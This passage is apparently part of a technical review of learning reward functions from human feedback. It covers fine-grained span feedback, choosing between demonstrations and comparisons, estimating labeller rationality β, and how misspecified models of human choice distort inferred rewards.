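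If people prefer the rewrite 69% of the time, developers who treat every rewrite as the winner of a comparison will have up to 31% of their labels wrong by those people's standard.

How well this works depends on the language model. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove particular words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 got the sentence exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest 8.2%. Much smaller models can now do the rewriting, including one with eight billion parameters in a 2025 experiment described below.

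*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that written comments in the HelpSteer3 dataset added only modestly to what choices between two responses showed about which one people preferred. This is partly because a choice is the most direct evidence of preference. The comments did help explain the size of the scores and why labellers disagreed.

### Marking the faulty part

A comment such as "one of the facts is wrong" leaves the algorithm to work out which fact is wrong. This is a credit assignment problem, as is working out which part of a response raised or lowered its overall score.

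Suppose a true sentence is worth 0.5 and a false one −0.5, and 75% of a model's sentences are true. An average sentence is then worth 0.25, and an average response of four sentences is worth 1. Now the model writes a response whose third sentence is false. Its total is also 1. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever does better than expected, so the result depends on where the reward arrives:

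| Sentence | Signal from one reward for the response | Signal from a reward for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, true | 0 | +0.25 |
| 2, true | 0 | +0.25 |
| 3, false | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4, true | 0 | +0.25 |

Training often includes a second network that predicts the final reward partway through a response. This network could learn to detect the false sentence and so recover the last column, but only from many scored responses.

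In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) first tested sentence-level rewards without new human labels, using an automatic toxicity detector to train GPT-2 to avoid toxic text. One version received a single reward at the end, and the other received a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. These drops add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two versions differed only in when the reward arrived. The most toxic of four outputs scored 0.192 on average for the original model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level rewards.

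For long answers to questions, labellers marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unverifiable statements and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each type of fault and added up the results:

reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factual accuracy + 0.3 × completeness

with relevance scored for each part of a sentence, accuracy for each sentence and completeness once at the end. For comparison, the same labellers stated preferences among four answers to each question. Both tasks took about six minutes per question.

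The model trained on the marks made fewer factual errors and wrote fewer irrelevant passages than the model trained on the preferences. But its lead in an overall comparison of 200 answers could easily be chance: people preferred it in 30.5% of cases and the other model in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

The marks show where a fault is but not how bad it is, so the researchers chose the weights themselves (0.3, 0.5 and 0.3). When the weight on relevance was raised from 0.2 to 0.4, the average answer shrank from 110 words to 75, and the share of sentences that the reward model classed as accurate fell from 86% to 76%. Labellers who compare answers overall make this trade-off themselves.

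*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) turned highlighted passages into comparisons. Labellers highlighted what they liked and disliked in a response and ticked reasons. Llama-3.1-8B then rewrote its own response, fixing one disliked passage at a time from left to right, and each version was treated as better than the one before. The two responses in each pair are nearly identical, so any difference in reward has to come from the passage that changed.

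Four people compared the trained models' responses, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings:

| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons between two responses | 1465 |
| Only the first fix in each response | 1525 |
| Original response against the fully rewritten one | 1612 |
| Every single fix | 1634 |

The last row's lead over ordinary comparisons corresponds to a win rate of about 73%. The lead is barely statistically significant, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. Labellers took 455 seconds to highlight and compare two responses, only 9% longer than just comparing them. Most of the gain came from the full rewrite, and splitting it into single fixes added little.

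No labeller checked that each fix was an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a half-corrected response may be worse than the original, for example because its style is inconsistent. Pairs this similar can also cause problems for DPO, which may widen the gap between the two responses' probabilities while lowering both. In their experiments, DPO sometimes failed catastrophically on the single fixes, so they used a different loss.

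Labellers agreed only moderately on which response was better, and hardly at all on which exact passages to mark. Wu and colleagues also found little agreement on where a fault begins and ends, but reasonable agreement on whether a given sentence contains one, so they scored whole sentences. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that their labellers weren't contradicting each other, because nobody had asked them to mark everything. That seems right, and it means an unmarked passage, like an unedited one, is weak evidence of approval.

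## Which kind of feedback should be requested, and does mixing kinds help?

Most of the methods so far assume a fixed kind of feedback and address only how to interpret it. A developer could instead let the robot choose which kind to request for each question, or collect several kinds and combine them. Either way, β matters more than it does with one kind of feedback.

### Choosing the most informative question

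Jeon and colleagues propose that the robot request whatever should reduce its uncertainty most. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits: one bit for two equally likely reward functions, two bits for four, and zero when the robot is certain. For each question it could ask, the robot

1. works out how likely each answer is, given what it currently believes
2. applies Bayes' rule to each answer and computes the entropy that would remain
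3. averages the remaining entropy over the answers and subtracts it from the current entropy.

The result is the expected information gain:

gain = H(r) − Σ P(answer) × H(r | answer)

Suppose a robot has to put a vase on one of 16 shelves. The labeller wants it on one shelf, which is worth 1, and the others are worth 0. The robot has narrowed the possibilities to four equally likely shelves, so its uncertainty is two bits. It can request a demonstration, in which the labeller puts the vase on any of the 16 shelves, or a comparison between two of the four.

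| Rationality coefficient β | Gain from a demonstration | Gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.47 |

A careful labeller's demonstration leaves little doubt about which shelf they want, while a comparison has an even chance of offering two shelves they don't want. But a careless labeller will often put the vase on one of the 12 shelves the robot had already excluded, and the robot learns nothing from that. A comparison avoids this because it offers only shelves the robot hasn't excluded.

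The same person can also have a different β for each kind of feedback. If their β is 0.5 when they handle the vase and 5 when they compare two pictures, the comparison provides 0.47 bits of information and the demonstration provides 0.01. A robot that assumed a β of 2 for both would request the demonstration.

The rule so far does not account for the labeller's time. Jeon and colleagues note that a developer can easily include it, for instance by dividing the gain by the minutes a question takes. At β = 5, a demonstration gives 3.6 times as much information as a comparison, so it is the better choice only if it takes less than 3.6 times as long.

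There is little evidence from human labellers on those times. In the two fault-marking studies described earlier, marking faults took labellers little or no extra time compared with stating preferences, but neither study included demonstrations.

### Measuring β for each kind of feedback

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it is worth measuring β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and stops. They tell a labeller which reward function to pursue, collect feedback, and find the β that makes that feedback most probable. Because they know the reward function, they also know the reward gaps between options, so they can tell a low β from a small gap. For example, if a labeller picks the better option in 15 out of 20 comparisons with a gap of 1, their β is ln(15/5), or about 1.1.

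In the experiments, a robot crossed a grid of 100 squares to reach a goal, and the reward depended on the colours of the squares it landed on. To give stop feedback, the labeller looked at the robot's planned route and chose when to end it. The researchers fitted β to feedback on four known reward functions, with five answers for each. The robot then had to infer an unknown reward from five more answers. They measured its regret, which is the share of the achievable improvement over random behaviour that the robot failed to gain.

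With very noisy simulated labellers, the fitted β led to much lower regret than a default of 1, and did about as well as the true β. This held for all three kinds of feedback.

People also make systematic mistakes, so Ghosal and colleagues simulated several biases that the choice formula doesn't describe. When demonstrators were both short-sighted and too focused on the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 for a robot that knew the exact biases. Fitting β didn't help with demonstrators who were too optimistic about what would happen next. Ghosal and colleagues point out that such a bias needn't affect every kind of feedback, because someone comparing two finished routes doesn't have to predict the results of each move as a demonstrator does. A developer who suspects this bias can therefore request comparisons instead of modeling it.

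The researchers also ran a user study with seven people, who gave demonstrations and comparisons but no stops. Each person gave five of each for five known reward functions, and the researchers inferred each reward using a β fitted to the other four functions. Fitting β helped with demonstrations but made little difference with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit of fitting was particularly large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request.

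The study is small, and the researchers deliberately made demonstrations hard by giving people slippery controls. It therefore shows that measuring β helps when one kind of feedback is much harder to give than another, but not how common such differences are. The participants were also told which rewards to pursue. A person's β could well be lower when they have to work out what they want, and a test with a known reward would not detect this.

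### Why it is safer to guess low

Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who can't measure β accurately to underestimate it. Their best argument is that a higher assumed β makes a labeller's mistakes count more heavily against the true reward. If the labeller picks an option that is worse by some gap, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × gap), which falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In a comparison with a gap of 1, a single mistake gives the true reward a likelihood of 0.27 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 5.

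A high β also makes the robot overconfident in general, because each answer then leaves fewer reward functions plausible.

They also claim that a low guess is harmless when the labeller never errs, because the true reward then maximises the likelihood whatever β the robot assumes, but this isn't true in general because the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose a labeller correctly picks A over B, and A is better by 1. If the robot assumes a β of 1, the true reward has a likelihood of 73%, but a reward under which A is better by 2 has a likelihood of 88%. A weaker claim that does hold is that the true reward's likelihood is never below 50% after a correct answer to a comparison, but can be arbitrarily close to zero after a wrong one.

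To see how much this asymmetry matters, suppose a robot starts with even odds between A being better than B by 1 and the two being equally good. In fact, A is better by 1. The table gives the probability the robot assigns to this being true after ten answers.

| Assumed β | Labeller picks A 7 times out of 10 | Labeller picks A 10 times out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59% | 72% |
| 1 | 69% | 98% |
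| 5 | 0.03% | 99.9% |

A labeller with a β of 1 would get about seven out of ten answers right. If the robot underestimates that β by a factor of five, it still favours the right conclusion, but if it overestimates β by the same factor, it becomes almost certain of the wrong one. At an assumed β of 5, each answer in favour of B divides the odds that A is better by about 75, while an answer in favour of A can at most double them, because the rival hypothesis also predicts that answer half the time.

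With a low guess, the robot still needs more answers to become confident, as the right-hand column shows. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β also made the learned reward values less accurate, although the robot behaved about as well.

The advice is less reliable for choosing between kinds of feedback. In one simulation, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops. The default of 1 greatly underestimated how informative comparisons were, and using the right β to choose questions was particularly important. In another, demonstrations were the most reliable kind and the default overestimated β for all three kinds, and using the right β to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

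### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Three of the results on this question seem to conflict, but they measure different things.

| Study | What it compares | Do labellers err? | More informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | One demonstration and one comparison | No | Demonstration |
| Larian and colleagues | All possible demonstrations and all possible comparisons | No | Comparisons |
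| Ghosal and colleagues | The best single question of each kind | Yes, depending on β | Comparison at low β, demonstration at high β |

Suppose a robot can take 1,000 routes to its goal. An error-free demonstration of the best route shows that it is at least as good as each of the other 999. Getting the same information from comparisons would take 999 questions, so a single demonstration provides much more information than a single comparison.

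But a demonstration doesn't rank the worse routes, and Larian and colleagues base their proof on this. Comparisons can reveal everything that a demonstration does, so a complete set of comparisons can't leave more reward functions open than a complete set of demonstrations. It leaves strictly fewer if, as Larian and colleagues assume, the demonstrations don't already imply the order of all the worse routes. However, putting 1,000 routes in order takes at least 8,500 comparisons, and the extra information matters only if the robot will have to choose among the worse routes, for example because the best one is blocked.

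Larian and colleagues also extended the five-question test described earlier to budgets of 1 to 20 randomly chosen questions. Demonstrations left the smallest region of possible rewards at every budget. The paper describes comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but in these measurements comparisons only came close, from about 15 questions on.

Ghosal and colleagues' result depends on noise, which the other two studies leave out. A noisy demonstrator often picks one of the many options that reveal nothing, as with the shelves, whereas a comparison can exclude those options. Ghosal and colleagues also built an artificial example in which this advantage disappears because the reward could vary in many separate ways. A comparison will then probably test one that doesn't matter to the labeller, so a demonstration can be better even when it is noisy.

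The third comparison is the relevant one for a developer with a limited budget, because people make mistakes and nobody can answer every possible question. In that comparison, which kind of feedback is better depends on β, so a developer can't tell without an estimate of it.

### Where to request feedback

The environment in which a labeller gives feedback can matter as much as the kind of feedback. If every route through a room crosses the same length of rug, no demonstration, comparison or stop in that room can show whether the labeller minds the rug. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if a second environment allows differences between trajectories that the first can't produce, feedback from the second would rule out some reward functions that even unlimited feedback from the first leaves open.

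Their algorithm first picks the environments that together reveal the most about the reward, then picks questions within them. They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated grid worlds, holding back ten from each set for the final test. The learned rewards led to almost no regret in the unseen environments, whichever kind of feedback the algorithm used. Asking the same number of randomly chosen questions led to clearly higher regret.

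In the grids that contained lava, stops worked better than comparisons when questions were chosen at random, although stops had revealed the least in the earlier tests. The simulated labeller stopped the robot just before it entered the lava, so the stops gave information about the most important hazard. Comparisons were less informative because two randomly chosen routes rarely differed in whether they touched lava.

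These results come from machine teaching, where the teacher already knows the true reward and looks for the smallest set of examples that would convey it. The experiments therefore show how little feedback could be enough in the best case, with error-free answers, but they don't test how a robot that doesn't know the reward would find the right questions.

### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Small grids allow exact calculations but are far from most applications. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback in ten larger environments: six in which a simulated body has to move, one with a robot arm and three about driving. They generated all the feedback from the true reward and from agents they had already trained to do the tasks well, instead of collecting it from people.

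| Kind of feedback | How the researchers simulated it |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10, based on the total reward of a segment |
| Comparison | The segment with the higher total reward wins, with close pairs left out |
| Demonstration | A segment by a trained agent, treated as better than random behaviour |
| Correction | A trained agent's better attempt from the same starting point, treated as better than the original |
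| Description | The average true reward of a cluster of similar steps |
| Descriptive preference | The cluster with the higher average reward wins |

For each environment, they used 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 clusters for the two descriptive kinds of feedback. They fitted a separate reward model to each kind and trained new agents on each model.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in several environments. The two descriptive kinds gave the best results overall, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. In some tasks, including swimming, every kind of feedback did much worse than training on the true reward.

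However, descriptions had a large advantage because each one carried more information than a comparison. A description gave the reward model a number for a particular kind of step, so the model didn't have to infer which step in a segment produced the reward. A comparison only showed which of two sums over as many as 50 steps was larger.

The amount of work would also differ. To provide descriptive feedback, a person would have to score thousands of combinations of joint positions and movements. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this feedback from people would be challenging.

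The researchers also added errors to the feedback. This moved the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from concentrating on nearly identical pairs. But the researchers chose the amount of noise for each kind of feedback themselves, and Ghosal and colleagues' work suggests that real differences in noise could change the ranking.

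The correlation between the learned and true rewards was a poor predictor of how well the agent performed. In a task with a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance even though this correlation was weak, while in a task with a four-legged robot, agents did poorly even though it was high.

This can happen because the researchers measured correlation on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. A learned reward can score all of that behaviour correctly and still give too high a score to some unusual movement that the agent discovers during training. Conversely, a reward that scores expert behaviour highly but doesn't distinguish bad behaviour from terrible behaviour will correlate poorly with the true reward, yet the agent may still learn the task from it. A developer who picks a kind of feedback because its reward model scores best on held-out data may therefore pick the wrong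 one.

### Does mixing kinds help?

Mixing kinds of feedback can help when the robot chooses well and the answers are reliable. Jeon and colleagues let a robot ask ten questions about routes through simulated grids, all answered without error, and tested what it learned in grids it hadn't seen. A robot that could choose between demonstrations and comparisons ended with lower regret than one limited to demonstrations, and needed fewer questions to get there than one limited to comparisons. It mostly requested demonstrations first and comparisons later. Once the robot knows roughly what the best behaviour looks like, another demonstration adds little, but a well-chosen comparison can still distinguish between the remaining reward functions.

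This order may partly result from how the robot chose. It scored a comparison by the less informative of its two possible answers and a demonstration by its average result, which favours demonstrations. The labellers also never made mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues warn against always starting with demonstrations, because at a low β comparisons can be more informative from the start.

Metz and colleagues instead combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the outputs of the separately trained reward models. In one running task, the combination matched the best single kind and clearly beat the six kinds' average performance. In a walking task, it did no better than that average, and sometimes worse.

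An average can easily lose information. Suppose one model's training data strongly supports scoring movement A 3 higher than movement B, while the other five models were trained on nothing like A and score it 1 lower. The average, (3 − 5)/6, puts A behind by about 0.33. Metz and colleagues also tried giving more weight to models with more certain estimates, which should help in such cases, but they suspect that the certainty estimates were poorly calibrated. Preliminary tests suggested that combining only some kinds of feedback works better than combining all six.

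Fitting one shared reward to all the feedback, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula, would avoid this problem, because a kind of feedback that carries no information about A would not affect A's reward. But if β were set too high for one kind, its mistakes would outweigh everything else. Metz and colleagues' results therefore show only that averaging is an unreliable way to mix kinds of feedback, not that mixing fails.

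### The choice of kind as evidence

If people are free to choose how they give feedback, the kind they choose can also reveal something about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call this a meta-choice and model it with the same exponential formula:

P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ × average reward from using kind i) / Σ exp(β₀ × average reward from using kind j)

The sum is over all available kinds of feedback. β₀ measures how closely people's choice between kinds follows the reward, and each kind still has its own β for choices within it.

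Suppose a robot is about to hit a vase, and its owner can either press its off button or push it aside. Any push would send it across a rug, and the robot doesn't know whether that is allowed. Switching off is worth 0, and a push is worth 1 if the rug is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden. If the robot considers only the choice between pressing the button and doing nothing, it learns nothing about the rug from a press, since hitting the vase would be bad either way. But with β₀ = 1, the owner chooses the button over a push 73% of the time if the rug is forbidden and 27% of the time if it is allowed. A robot that takes this choice into account and starts with even odds will raise its probability that the rug is forbidden to 73% after a press.

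Jeon and colleagues tested this with simulated people who could correct a robot or switch it off near a patch of lava. A robot that also learned from which kind of feedback people chose ruled out more reward functions and had lower regret than one that didn't, and its advantage grew with β₀. When the simulated people chose at random but the robot assumed they had a reason, its beliefs were badly distorted and its regret was high. If people did choose for a reason, getting β₀ somewhat wrong did little harm. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring the choice of feedback when people turn out to be bad at choosing.

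No people took part in that experiment, and real owners may choose a kind of feedback for reasons unrelated to the rug. For example, they may be able to reach the off button but not the robot's arm. If pushing the robot takes an effort worth 2, even an owner who allows the rug will press the button 73% of the time, compared with 95% for one who forbids it. A press then raises the probability that the rug is forbidden only to 57%, but a robot that ignores the effort will still estimate it at 73%.

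## How wrong does the reward become when the model of the labeller is wrong?

All the methods so far infer a reward by assuming something about how people choose, such as the exponential formula, a flip rate or a threshold. A developer can replace a bad assumption with a better one, but the better one may also be false, and the labels may never reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation couldn't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person turns wants into actions.

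### Five explanations of one action

In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice can fold and let Bob take the money, or call, in which case the better hand wins it. She calls. The first two explanations below come from the example, and the other three apply the paper's general argument to it.

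| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To win money | Sensibly. Going by the cards, she expects to win |
| To let Bob win, because she wants to seduce him | Sensibly. Going by his confidence, she expects him to win |
| To lose money | Perversely. She expects to win and always picks what serves her worst |
| Nothing at all | By habit. She would call whatever she wanted |
| To call, for its own sake | Sensibly |

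Armstrong and Mindermann call the second column the "planner", the rule that maps a reward function to behaviour. With a suitable planner, any reward function fits any behaviour, since the planner could be a habit that doesn't depend on the reward.

The third row has a counterpart in the Bradley-Terry model, where a β of −1 and a gap of −1 predict the same choices as a β of 1 and a gap of 1. The negative values describe someone who wants B but usually picks the wrong option.

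Scientists normally choose among explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here:

1. Measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and suppose that describing everything a person does takes a million bits.
2. A reward function and planner that reproduce this behaviour need about a million bits too, because running the planner on the reward function generates the behaviour.
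3. "She wants whatever she does" and "it's all habit" need only a few bits more than the behaviour itself, so they are among the simplest explanations.
4. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner then adds little more than two minus signs.

The first half of step 4 is an informal argument, not a proof, and it assumes a programming language in which operations like "reverse the sign" are short.

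A system that concluded that Alice wants whatever she does would copy all of her mistakes. If the reward stays completely open, the system has no safe behaviour to choose either. Any behaviour falls short of the best, under some possible reward function, by at least half of the largest shortfall that any behaviour could have.

We can still infer rewards if we make assumptions, and even modest ones help considerably. Assuming that people choose better than chance, so that β is positive, rules out the third row. If we also assume that Alice acts sensibly on what she knows, we could decide between the first two by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Ghosal and colleagues measure β by assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes with an assigned reward as with their own. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will determine the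 rest. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong, so people must already share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone.

### When a nearly correct model fails

Any model of a labeller will always be somewhat wrong, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between the labeller's real and predicted behaviour, and the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

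For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, there is a labeller who is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every situation, but whose inferred reward is wrong by more than half of the largest possible squared distance. This labeller has a tiny bias at exactly the demonstrated actions.

In a simple case, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a robot tries to infer from the choice whether they like low or high numbers. The person likes low numbers but is also drawn to a sliver of numbers right next to 1. Suppose the sliver is half a trillionth wide and the person picks numbers in it a billion times as often as the model predicts. They still choose from it only about 0.03% of the time, so the model describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But if the robot's only demonstration is the number 1, it will infer that the person likes high numbers.

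The demonstration is "likely" only in the sense that no other single number is more probable. Of 10,000 ordinary choices by the same person, about three would fall in the sliver, far too few to change the estimate. Hong and colleagues accept that their construction is unlikely in practice.

### When the error is bounded

Their second result applies to representative data:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

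The condition is strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of a choice's probability against the reward parameters, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least c. It then has a single peak and no flat stretches. With plenty of data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The fit picks the reward with the lowest average loss. The loss at the true reward exceeds that minimum by at most the divergence between the labeller and the model.
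2. Because the loss bends upwards by at least c, moving a distance d away from the minimum raises it by at least c × d²/2.
3. So c × d²/2 can't be larger than the divergence, which rearranges to the bound.

Hong and colleagues impose the condition on both the labeller's real behaviour and the model, but this version of the argument requires it only for the model. The bound covers only the error from a wrong model, and having too few labels adds further error.

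The condition is plausible when a higher reward for an option always makes people more likely to choose it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 meets the condition for a single reward gap, provided that the gap has a known limit. The bend at any gap is P(A) × P(B), which shrinks as the choice becomes easier:

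| Largest possible gap | c | Largest error in the gap at a divergence of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.73 |

So the guarantee is much weaker for strong preferences. Its limit on the squared error is also proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence lowers the limit on the error by only 29%.

The bound can be close to the real error when labels are flipped at random. Suppose the true gap is 3, which is also the largest gap allowed, and 5% of the records are reversed. The divergence from the plain Bradley-Terry model is then 0.018, so the bound on the error is 0.89. Fitting the plain model gives a gap of 2.28, so the actual error is 0.72.

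The condition fails when one choice fits two very different rewards. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks as the parameter varies, and a small error in the model can move the best fit from one peak to the other. Neural networks also generally don't meet the condition with respect to their weights, so the theorem gives no direct guarantee for the reward models that language-model developers use.

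Simple experiments gave encouraging results. In three grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer place worth 1. Some of these people underestimated how often their moves would go astray, and others cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, the unknown was the position of the landing pad. The reward error stayed small whenever the divergence was small.

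The researchers also collected flights from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate these flights, then changed the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to this network. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as they did so. But every step moved the assumed model closer to the right one, whereas a developer's next model may correct one bias and introduce another. Each experiment also had only one unknown number to infer.

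Hong and colleagues also derive bounds on the divergence for particular biases, but these are very loose. For a person in the grid world who discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step instead of 0.98, with five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound is 1,200. For comparison, someone who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.6 from a model that predicts all five equally.

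### Options the person never had

One common error is to misjudge the choice set, the options the person was choosing from. A shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper packet beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* classifies errors in the robot's assumptions about which options a person could choose from. It groups them by whether the assumed set has options missing, added or both, and by whether the best option was available to the person. It excludes cases in which the person picks an option outside the assumed set, because the robot can then detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour.

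The researchers simulated 24 cases of each kind, with demonstrations in grids containing lava and a goal. The table gives the average reward lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set. A negative number means the wrong assumption helped.

| Robot's assumed choice set | Was the best option open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Options added | Yes | −0.04 |
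| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Options added | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The first three errors are mild because the person demonstrated the best option of all. If the robot wrongly includes extra options, it still correctly infers that the person's choice is better than them. The first two rows are exact opposites because swapping the robot's set with the person's turns each case in one row into a case in the other. The paper proves that such errors cancel on average if both directions are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either set.

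In the last two rows, the robot believes that the person turned down something better. Suppose a person dislikes lava, but every available route crosses either five or six squares of it, so they choose five. The robot assumes the available routes crossed zero, one or five squares. Let each square be worth −1 if the person dislikes lava and 1 if they like it, with β = 1 and even prior odds. With the real choice set, the robot would be 73% sure that the person dislikes lava. With the imagined one, it becomes 99.5% sure that they like it, because the chosen route would be the worst option for someone who dislikes lava.

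The learner can mistake the person's choice for the worst one only if its assumed choice set leaves out everything worse, so the paper suggests assuming a large set. That barely helps in this example, because the robot is still 98% sure that the person likes lava after it adds the six-square route back to its set. The paper's own illustration of the fourth row has a similar problem, since the robot correctly learns that the person dislikes lava but wrongly infers that they like long routes. A large set is safer if people can do what they think best, as the second row shows, but otherwise the robot needs to know what stopped them.

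The average of 2.06 is also quite uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.3. The typical loss was zero in every row, and a few extreme cases, including one of 24.7, raised the average in the last row. The reasoning in the lava example is better evidence than this average that this kind of error can reverse the reward.

Another test used a more realistic mistake. People considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the endpoint. The robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Including this one extra option lowered the robot's reward by 0.67.

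### Biases that reveal what people want

Biased behaviour isn't necessarily less informative than rational behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight biases by changing the equation a rational agent uses to calculate the value of each state. Their simulated people were, for example, too optimistic, too short-sighted or too confident of controlling chance events. In tests on 20 small random environments, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting where a robot with the correct model of the bias learned more about the reward than it did from a rational person.

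This happens when a bias makes people with different wants behave differently. In a driving simulation, the robot had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had, so there were two bits to learn:

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information about the reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits |
| 5 | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 bits |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the same two cars, whatever they wanted. Among drivers who planned fewer steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by going off the road.

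Chan and colleagues picked the best setting for each bias after seeing the results, so the study shows that biases can help, not that they usually do. The people were all simulated, each with one bias, and the robot was given the exact type and strength of that bias.

Ignoring a person's bias can be worse than learning nothing from them. Suppose a person can walk to a nearby prize worth 1 or a distant one, which the robot thinks is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4. The person doesn't plan far enough ahead to consider the distant prize, so they always take the near one. A robot that knows this keeps its even odds. A robot that assumes noisy but unbiased choices with β = 1 lowers its probability that the distant prize is worth 4 from 50% to 9% after one trip, and to less than 0.1% after three. If the distant prize is worth 4, the second robot's estimate is now less accurate than if it had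 ignored the person.

Chan and colleagues also found in simulations that treating biased people as noisily rational was sometimes worse than keeping the robot's starting probabilities for different rewards. In many cases, the robot did better if it knew the type of bias, even if it was wrong about how strong the bias was. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness also worked better than assuming none.

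The noisily rational model had a fixed β of 10, so part of this damage may come from assuming too high a β, which Ghosal and colleagues warn against. In the prize example, an assumed β of 0.1 would lower the probability only to 38% after three trips.

These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' bound, which limits the error only when the model is close to the person's real behaviour. A model that predicts a 95% chance of choosing the distant prize is very far from the behaviour of a person who never considers it.

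### Training people to fit the model

Developers could also keep the model and change how people give labels. Chan and colleagues suggest teaching demonstrators to act short-sightedly, because the robot might learn more. Knox and colleagues suspected that training or the interface could affect whether people judge a clip by its outcome or by the quality of the decisions in it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests this with a grid-based delivery game like theirs.

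The researchers tried to get people to base their preferences on either partial return, the total reward within a clip, or regret, the shortfall from the best possible play. One group saw the relevant number next to each clip, and a second learned how to calculate it. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

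| Method | Target | Answers fit the target better? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the number | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Show the number | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | Yes | No |
| Training, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | Yes, slightly | Yes |
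| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the number is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate it would already know the reward. Developers can use training and new questions in practice, but these tests had only nine or ten people per group. The researchers judged the results in the last column by comparing curves, without a significance test. In the sixth row, the learned reward improved even though the answers hadn't moved towards the target, so some of the other improvements may also be due to chance.

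In the third row, people followed the partial-return model closely after training, but the learned reward was poor. The researchers attribute this to the model's failure to identify the reward, which better answers can't fix. The paper nevertheless concludes that all the training improved the learned rewards.

Training in regret may have failed to carry over to a new game because it was tiring. People taught to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating than those taught partial return. Untrained people also already judged clips largely by regret, which left less room for improvement.

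A new question can also have an unexpected effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked some people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw their attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as to the reward on the way. The answers moved significantly towards regret instead.

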